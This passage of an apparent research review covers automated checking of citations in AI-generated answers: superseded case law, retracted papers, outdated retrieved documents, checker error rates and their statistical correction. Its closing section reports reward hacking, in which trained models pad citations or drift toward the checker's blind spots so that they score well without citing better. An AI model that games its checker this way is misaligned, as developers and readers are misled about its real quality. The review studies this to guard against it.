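| Control | The new document, on the same date | The 2019 decision, in 2020 | Valid |
| Date control | The old document, before its replacement | *Dunn* for the eviction rule, in 2018 | Valid |
| Decoy | An old document that a newer one updated but did not replace | *Dunn* for the email rule, in 2020 | Valid |

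A checker that flags every old source will detect the fault but fail the date control. A checker that flags a source whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will fail the decoy. Both checkers would score very well if the test left out these valid answers.

Each version of a statute must be labeled with the period when it was in force. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), law students marked the start and end dates of provisions across 13 amended versions of Chinese codes from 2000 to 2025. A program can use such dates to generate the question types in *LexKairos* (2026), which ask when a version took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a particular version was in force on a given date.

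A benchmark's reference answers can also become outdated. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, warns that scoring old court decisions against current law makes it hard to separate a model's reasoning from changes in the law since the decision. It adds that a benchmark without dates can become outdated without anyone noticing, and gives the original NitiBench, two years after its release, as an example.

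Models do worse on questions about recent changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models without retrieval on medical advice that had been reversed. All scored at or near 100% on reversals from years before their training, but on recent ones Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and Qwen2.5-7B 61%. The two sets used different questions, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than recency.

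### When the record has gaps

Shah and colleagues used their test on four language models acting as judges. With a line from the correct replacement record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, which a simple lookup would also do. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges could also read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. These are the faults they caught among those 24:

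| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record presented as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with an incomplete record than with no record. The judges passed most of the missed faults without comment. Deleting a different random half of the replacements gave the same result. When the record was described as unverified or incomplete, three of the judges again caught most of the faults it had made them miss, but false alarms on the decoys also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 decoys with the warning and none without it.

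The published counts suggest that it would be better to run the lookup separately and not show the judge the record. The lookup would catch the 24 faults still in the damaged record, and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24 from the texts, for a total of 47. Gemini caught only 25 when it saw the damaged record. The drawback would be Gemini's six false alarms on the 48 decoys.

Those results may be too optimistic for case law. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new RFCs have nearly identical titles, and the judges seem to have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement. Among the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 faults, Claude caught 7, and Gemma caught 2. An overruling decision almost never shares its name with the case it overrules. Some decoys are also debatable, because a reader could reasonably prefer an update that introduces a new version of a protocol.

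### Retracted papers

In science, the closest equivalent to a red flag is a retraction notice, which a journal publishes when it withdraws a paper. Crossmark, a button on many article pages, shows whether the publisher has corrected or retracted the article. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a cancer paper, retracted in May 2025, that has a red banner on the publisher's site and a warning at the top of its PubMed record. A retraction usually covers the whole paper, so the scorer rarely has to work out which point it affected.

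These systems record less than a citator does. When a better trial overturns an older finding, the older paper is not normally retracted or corrected, so Crossmark shows no update. A review article that repeats a retracted result is the scientific equivalent of *Reynolds*.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. It asked them five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited. Two questions asked for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles on it, one asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

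| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on fixed databases that don't regularly synchronize with PubMed or Crossmark. The test covered only 15 papers, so ChatGPT 5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. All the tools have probably changed since.

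A tool can also do well on the overview questions by failing to find the paper. The same problem affects a 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The magazine asked questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to 5 of them, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without a warning. Elicit may have filtered out retracted papers, or it may have cited fewer papers overall. Testing it on similar papers in good standing would show which explanation is right, and Labenbacher and colleagues added a set of such papers to their study for this reason.

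Tests on a single paper are even less reliable. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the blogger aarontay tried several tools on one well-publicized retracted paper about mentorship. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, although it had flagged none of the 17 papers it used in the magazine's test.

Scorers also need a rule for hedged answers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which chatbots were asked to pick out retracted papers. They gave definite answers in April, but by July they were calling some papers "worth double-checking". Labenbacher and colleagues count vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. That is sensible for a retracted paper, but a vague warning about a sound paper should then count against the tool too.

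*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access for both missed retractions and false claims of retraction. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers, the models identified between 12% and 18% as retracted. When tested on 34,070 papers in good standing, they wrongly labeled a paper as retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers (0.06%).

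Even that tiny false-positive rate matters because retractions are rare. If 20 of 10,000 papers are retracted, a model with these average error rates would catch three and wrongly flag about six valid papers. The models did better when a paper was labeled as retracted. The set of valid papers mistakenly included three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and when the models received the full text, they answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

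Rarity also weakens overall scores. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes this measure for AI systems that write research papers:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

The formula rightly leaves out neutral mentions of a retracted paper's history. But a system that cites broadly will often score about 0.998 without checking anything, so the score is informative only on topics where retractions are concentrated. The score also misses uncited reliance, because repeating a retracted finding without a citation does not lower it.

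The paper cites two studies that avoid the problem of rarity by starting from retracted work. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or other concerns. The other, *AI misuse of retracted literature*, found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok 3 used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

### Old and new documents in the same prompt

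Benchmarks for general knowledge usually give a model outdated documents and grade its answer. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the largest, *HoH*, which has 96,124 questions. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, used software to find sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model write questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. A model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying it doesn't know and −1 for a wrong answer.

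Llama-3.1-70B averaged 51.7% on a sample of 10,000 questions, and two smaller models scored 40.0% and 29.9%. The penalty makes these scores lower than ordinary accuracy, so a model that always answered would need to be right 76% of the time to score 51.7%. Adding outdated passages to current ones lowered the scores by at least 20%, even though the prompt included the current date, each document's date, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

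Ahmed and colleagues counted only cases in which a model answered correctly on its own, then changed to a wrong answer after seeing one outdated document. Their 317 questions cover law, medicine, software and platform policies. With a neutrally worded document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones and a Qwen model changed 37%. With an added instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%, so these higher rates partly measure obedience to the prompt. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones, probably under the same instruction.

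Their most useful experiment changed only the date of the question, so that the same old document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Models made little use of the dates alone. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. A publication date is therefore a poor substitute for an end date, which a citator or a retraction notice provides.

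Many benchmarks can't show this difference because the newest document is always the right one. In the test set from *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), correct documents are one week to three months old and outdated ones are six months to three years old. A system that always chose the newer document would never choose an outdated one in this test, but in practice it would fail whenever the older source was still correct. *FRESCO* (2026) makes this shortcut less effective by including current passages that don't answer the question.

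These benchmarks already label each document as current or outdated, so they could measure citations with little extra work. A scorer would count how often responses cite an outdated document and how often they give the outdated answer without citing one.

Sometimes the system doesn't retrieve the newer document. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. A search by meaning finds the original report of the flaw, but the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents because it uses different words. The system answers that the flaw is unpatched and cites the report, which supports that answer. A checker that reads only the retrieved documents can't detect the error.

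Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep outdated documents out of the prompt by ranking search results on relevance, date and signs that a document had been replaced. With this method and accurate dates, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the method helped little, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

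## Whether automated checking scales

A person can check the citations in one answer in a few minutes, but a publisher or RAG system operator may have tens of thousands to check. Software can check that many cheaply. The harder problems are the sources the software can't open and the number of citations it flags for people to review.

### Three checks in sequence

A complete check of one citation has three steps:

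1. Look the source up in an index. If there is no record, try other indexes, and have a person confirm the result before anyone calls the source invented.
2. Get the source's text, find the passages that bear on the claim, and judge whether they support it.
3. Look for later events that displaced the source, and decide whether any of them affects the point for which the answer cites it.

The existence check comes first because software can't read a source that doesn't exist. The lookup in step 3 could run before step 2, since a citator needs only the case's citation. But deciding whether a red flag matters requires the claim and the passage, so that decision has to come after step 2.

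| Check | What it needs | Work for the software | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | An index of publications or cases | A lookup | Web pages, very new works and obscure ones |
| It supports the claim | The source's text and the claim in context | Reading a whole document | Paywalled papers |
| It still holds | A current record of later events | A lookup, then reading the later document | Proprietary citators, and scientific findings that nobody formally retracted |

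Like the first step, the last two need a "not checked" result, because a paywalled paper hasn't passed the support check and a case that no citator covers hasn't passed the third check.

### Cost and time

Checking whether a citation exists is quick. CourtListener's lookup service takes 250 citations per request, so 10,000 US case citations need 40 requests. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on a benchmark of 2,526 scholarly references. Most of the models took 1 to 10 seconds per reference, so checking 10,000 references one at a time would take about 3 to 28 hours.

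Support checks cost more because a model has to read the cited document. *Understanding before verifying* puts the cost at 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation, or $110 to $122 for 10,000. About one cent of that pays for finding the relevant sentences in the full text, so a cheaper judge saves almost nothing. The estimate leaves out obtaining the papers, which the researchers did by hand. They started with 2,000 pairs of citing and cited articles and ended with 957 usable pairs.

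Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, timed a tool that checks whole manuscripts for peer reviewers. The median manuscript had 39 references and about 60 claims, and checking it took 634 seconds, or roughly 10 seconds per claim. Finding and downloading the cited papers usually took most of that time.

Accuracy also depends on finding the right passage. In a test on 100 biomedical citations, the tool's model gave the right verdict for 73% when given passages chosen by annotators, and for 64% when given the three passages the tool had found. *Understanding before verifying* improved the search by first rewriting each claim to remove anything the cited paper wasn't expected to support. This raised the share of relevant sentences found from 50% to 64%, and all 18 classifiers in the study got their best scores with automatically retrieved evidence when they used the results of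 this search.

For the third check, looking up a case in an existing citator costs little beyond the subscription. Most of the expense is in building the citator's record, which took vLex two years of editing.

### Sources the software cannot open

Mocan and colleagues searched for free full texts of 992 references from 23 papers and found 57.6%. The share was 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 texts they did not find, 231 had no free copy anywhere, 77 lacked an identifier, and 113 had a free copy that their search missed. Finding those 113 would have raised coverage only to 69%. About 7% of the downloaded files were the wrong paper.

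A checker catches fewer errors when it can't access the text of some papers. A judge that detects 80% of misattributions in the papers it reads would detect 46% of all misattributions at 57.6% coverage, and 28% at the biomedical coverage rate. This assumes that misattributions are equally common in papers with and without a free copy, which nobody can verify without paying for access.

Web pages pose a different problem because they may be available one day and not the next. *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a legal question-answering system, compared a model's checks with a later human audit of 65 claims. The auditor could not reach 15 of the 20 addresses that the model had reached, and the model had labeled as unreachable 10 of the 15 that the auditor did reach. Some of the difference arose because the two used different software and connections. A checker should therefore save a copy of every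 page it judges so that a person can later review the same text.

In US law, the text of cases is fairly easy to obtain. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announces that AI agents on Google's legal platform can search CourtListener's opinions and citation networks, for example to check every citation in a brief. But a citation network shows only which later cases cite a decision, not how they treated it. The most complete records of treatment, in Shepard's and KeyCite, are proprietary. AI tools built on those records can also be closed to outside researchers, as Magesh and colleagues found with Westlaw's.

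### What 10,000 citations would produce

The following illustrative example assumes that the software can open every source and that each check runs on all 10,000 citations. Sensitivity means a checker's recall, and specificity is the share of good citations it passes.

| | Non-existent | Misattributed | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed true rate | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| Assumed sensitivity | 95% | 80% | 70% |
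| Assumed specificity | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| Bad citations | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bad citations flagged | 19 | 800 | 140 |
| Good citations flagged | 100 | 900 | 490 |
| Total flags | 119 | 1,700 | 630 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| Bad citations missed | 1 | 200 | 60 |

The first rate is slightly above what İlter's re-audit found in survey papers. The second is slightly below the 11.9% rate of major errors that *How Are Citations Wrong?* quotes from a manual audit, and the third is a guess.

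Non-existence has the most accurate checker in the table but the lowest share of correct flags, because invented citations are so rare.

The three checks together raise 2,449 flags, of which 959 are correct, and miss 261 faults. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 200 hours to review them. Reading the source behind every citation at the same speed would take over 800 hours. The software therefore saves about three quarters of the reading but misses about a fifth of the faults. The computing costs little more than $100, far less than 200 hours of skilled work.

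Existence checkers have performed worse in tests than the 95% and 99% in the table. In Kim and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from memory, caught 48% of bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. If 2% of references were bad, 16% of its flags would be correct, the best result among the independent tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of bad references but wrongly flagged 16% of real ones. At the 0.2% rate in the example, it would raise about 1,600 flags to find 18 invented sources.

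Giving a model free access to databases made false alarms more common. Sonnet's false alarm rate rose to 43%, because the agent tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. A two-stage design did much better, catching 99% of bad references with a 3.7% false alarm rate. Rule-based software settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a model. Kim and colleagues present this result as an upper bound, since they developed the software alongside the benchmark. Even with that performance, only about 5% of the flags would be correct if 0.2% of references were bad.

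### Estimating the true rate from the flags

The share of citations that a checker flags can be far from the share that are bad. In the example, the support judge flags 17% when the true rate is 10%. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 gives the true rate p:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed flag rate is the sum of correctly flagged bad citations, sensitivity × p, and wrongly flagged good citations, (1 − specificity) × (1 − p), where p is the true share of bad citations. Solving for p gives the formula. For the support judge, it gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

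The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the checker is barely better than chance. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a denominator of 0.09 when Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 when it graded another's. Fiedler also shows that using one model's calibration to correct another's score can make the worse model appear better.

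When the true rate of an error is low, even a decent checker can estimate it poorly. In the superseded column, 4.9 points of the 6.3% observed rate are false alarms, assuming a specificity of 95%. If the specificity were 94%, the same observed rate would mean a true rate of 0.5%, and if it were 96%, the true rate would be 3.5%. Measuring specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 citations that people have already confirmed as good.

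Few studies have large calibration sets. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a case in which about 200 human-labeled examples produce a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for a misattribution rate of 10% to 25%, but not for a rate of 2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated a model on 164 pairs of peer review comments, then corrected for the model's errors on 65,704 pairs. The model made 3 false matches among 94 dissimilar pairs, so its false match rate could be from 1% to 9%. The study includes this uncertainty in its intervals, but must assume that the model's error rates were the same across all the pairs.

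A model's error rates can change while its name stays the same. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. If the true rate were 2% and sensitivity hadn't changed, correcting September's flags with the May figure would give an estimate of about 12%.

### Errors in long answers

Small error rates add up in a long answer. If an answer has 20 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per citation.

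If the errors are not independent, the same 2% overall error rate could mean that anywhere from 2% to 40% of such answers contain an error, depending on how much the errors cluster.

False alarms add up in the same way. With the specificities in the example, a good citation passes all three checks 85% of the time. If the false alarms are independent, only 4% of flawless 20-citation answers would pass without a flag, so an operator who withheld every flagged answer would withhold nearly all the flawless ones. Readers can use automated checks at this level of accuracy to choose which citations to look at, but operators can't rely on them to decide whether a long answer is fit to release.

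### Grading by hand or by model

Magesh and colleagues, who graded their legal answers by hand, argue that letting such tools "check themselves", a popular method elsewhere, is unsuitable for law because so much depends on following the right authority. The tools' mistakes support this. Westlaw's tool wrote that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska decision didn't cite *Millbrook*. A model that gets the ranks of courts wrong when it writes may well do so when it grades. Magesh and colleagues accept that hand grading is slow and expensive, and they consider the time and expense part of using these tools responsibly.

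Later evidence suggests that a model can answer a narrower question fairly well. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal system in which a model drafts an answer and a second copy of the same model compares each claim with its cited passage. The second copy is given the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. On 148 claims that two law-trained annotators had also judged, 80% of its flags were right, and it flagged 88% of the poorly supported claims. Its finer labels, such as "partial" and "miscited", agreed only weakly with the annotators' labels.

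This is close to the self-checking that the Stanford team rejected, and it worked better than their argument implies. But the system gave the checker the relevant passages, and the checker did not have to find out whether a later court had overruled them.

Results are worse when the task is broader. In Mocan and colleagues' test on eight complete manuscripts, the tool's four-way verdict matched the human one for 71% of citations. When they disagreed, the tool most often chose "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that automatic grades differed substantially from those of human examiners on a Polish legal qualification exam. Grading an exam means judging a whole legal argument, so this result is weak evidence about how well models compare one claim with one passage. It does support grading the Stanford questions by hand, since those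 asked whether a full answer stated the law correctly.

### How people can share the work

Large conferences have people review only what the software flags. ICLR (2026), a major AI conference, ran an automated reference check on its submissions and found a "significant false positive rate", partly because some authors had translated foreign titles into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, had experts review every flagged citation in its accepted papers for 2026 and rejected over 100 papers.

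This design protects authors from false accusations, but it can't show how many bad references the software missed. In the example with 10,000 citations, reviewers who saw only the support judge's 1,700 flags would not see the 200 misattributions among the other 8,300.

Automatic correction without a reviewer is riskier. *AtomCite* (2026), which checks citations to pages within a document, can delete a citation or point it to another page. According to the paper, a wrong deletion removes truthful content, and a wrong redirection can attach an invented claim to a plausible page.

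People can estimate how many faults automated checking misses by reviewing a random sample of all citations. If they review 400 and find that 10% are misattributed, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But random sampling is unreliable for rare faults. If 0.2% of citations have invented sources, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 400 includes none of them.

Auditors can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged citations separately, because a judge can make errors in both groups at different rates. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two authors audited a model's verdicts on whether web evidence supported a claim. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. If a judge with these error rates called 20% of claims unsupported, the true figure would be about 15%.

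*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests a finer version that groups a model's outputs by the model's stated confidence and samples from each group. This requires confidence scores that help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a median confidence of 95% whether its verdict was right or wrong.

Human labels can also correct the judge's overall rate directly. Suppose a judge flags 17% of all citations, and in a random sample it flags 18% while people find 11% bad. The judge overstated the rate by seven points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 10%. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method held up better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was weak. The method needs fresh labels for each system, which avoids the mistake of reusing another system's calibration.

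When there isn't time to review every flag, *Understanding before verifying* suggests starting with citations that support central conclusions, numbers, or claims with serious practical consequences.

### Training a system against its checker

Developers can also use an automatic checker to improve the system, by training the model to earn high scores or by making it rewrite answers until they pass. The model may then learn to satisfy the checker without citing any better.

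*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to apply access rules and cite the rules behind its decision, a task where software can compute the right answer exactly. When the reward depended only on whether the cited rules were sufficient, the model padded its answers with extra citations. Its true score was lower than that of a model trained with the exact reward in every repeated run, and the difference was significant in most of them. The task used formal rules rather than documents, but rewarding citation recall and ignoring precision would create the same incentive.

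A better checker reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with another model deciding which criteria each answer met. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward rose sharply while scores from an independent panel of models improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel more often at the start, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close together, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met.

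Rewriting answers to satisfy a checker can make them worse, even without any training. Qian and colleagues had their system rewrite an answer for up to three rounds, until the checker approved nearly all of its claims. Only 48.1% of the final answers reached the right conclusion with citations that all led to retrieved passages. The figure was 70.8% when the system instead released any draft with the required structure and attached the checker's verdicts without requiring its approval. The checker wasn't reliable enough for such a strict threshold, so the system rewrote almost every answer, and the answers got worse with each round.

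Training also invalidates the correction for the checker's errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a robotics survey whose argument applies more widely, explains that training moves a system's outputs toward the cases that the checker gets wrong. Suppose the support judge in the example catches 80% of misattributions before training but only 50% afterwards, because the model has learned to write the kind the judge accepts. If 10% of citations are still misattributed, the judge now flags 14%. Applying the correction formula with the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 5.7%, so the developer would report that misattributions had fallen by almost half when the rate had not changed. To avoid this error, the developer needs a new human-labeled sample after each round of training and must not train on it.
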